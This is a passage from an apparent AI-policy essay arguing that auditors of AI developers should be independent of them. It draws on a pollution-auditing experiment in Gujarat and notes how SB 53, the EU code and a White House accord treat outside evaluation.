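A developer that knew this, and expected the auditor to publish what it found, would be much more careful about all of its claims.

The harder problem is that developers will hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can choose one known for it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For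 a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

A model's intentions are harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, so rechecking would be less effective for AI. If anything, that difficulty makes the choice of auditor more important, because it gives an auditor who wants to please a client more room for judgement. Governments could copy the other parts of the experiment fairly cheaply by having developers pay into a fund and having someone other than the developers assign the auditors.

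Refusing payment, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, removes one conflict of interest, but investigators still need the company's permission to enter and may want to be invited back. SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation. The EU's code calls for one, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Readers of the first audits under the White House accord should therefore check who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the company could remove findings before publication.
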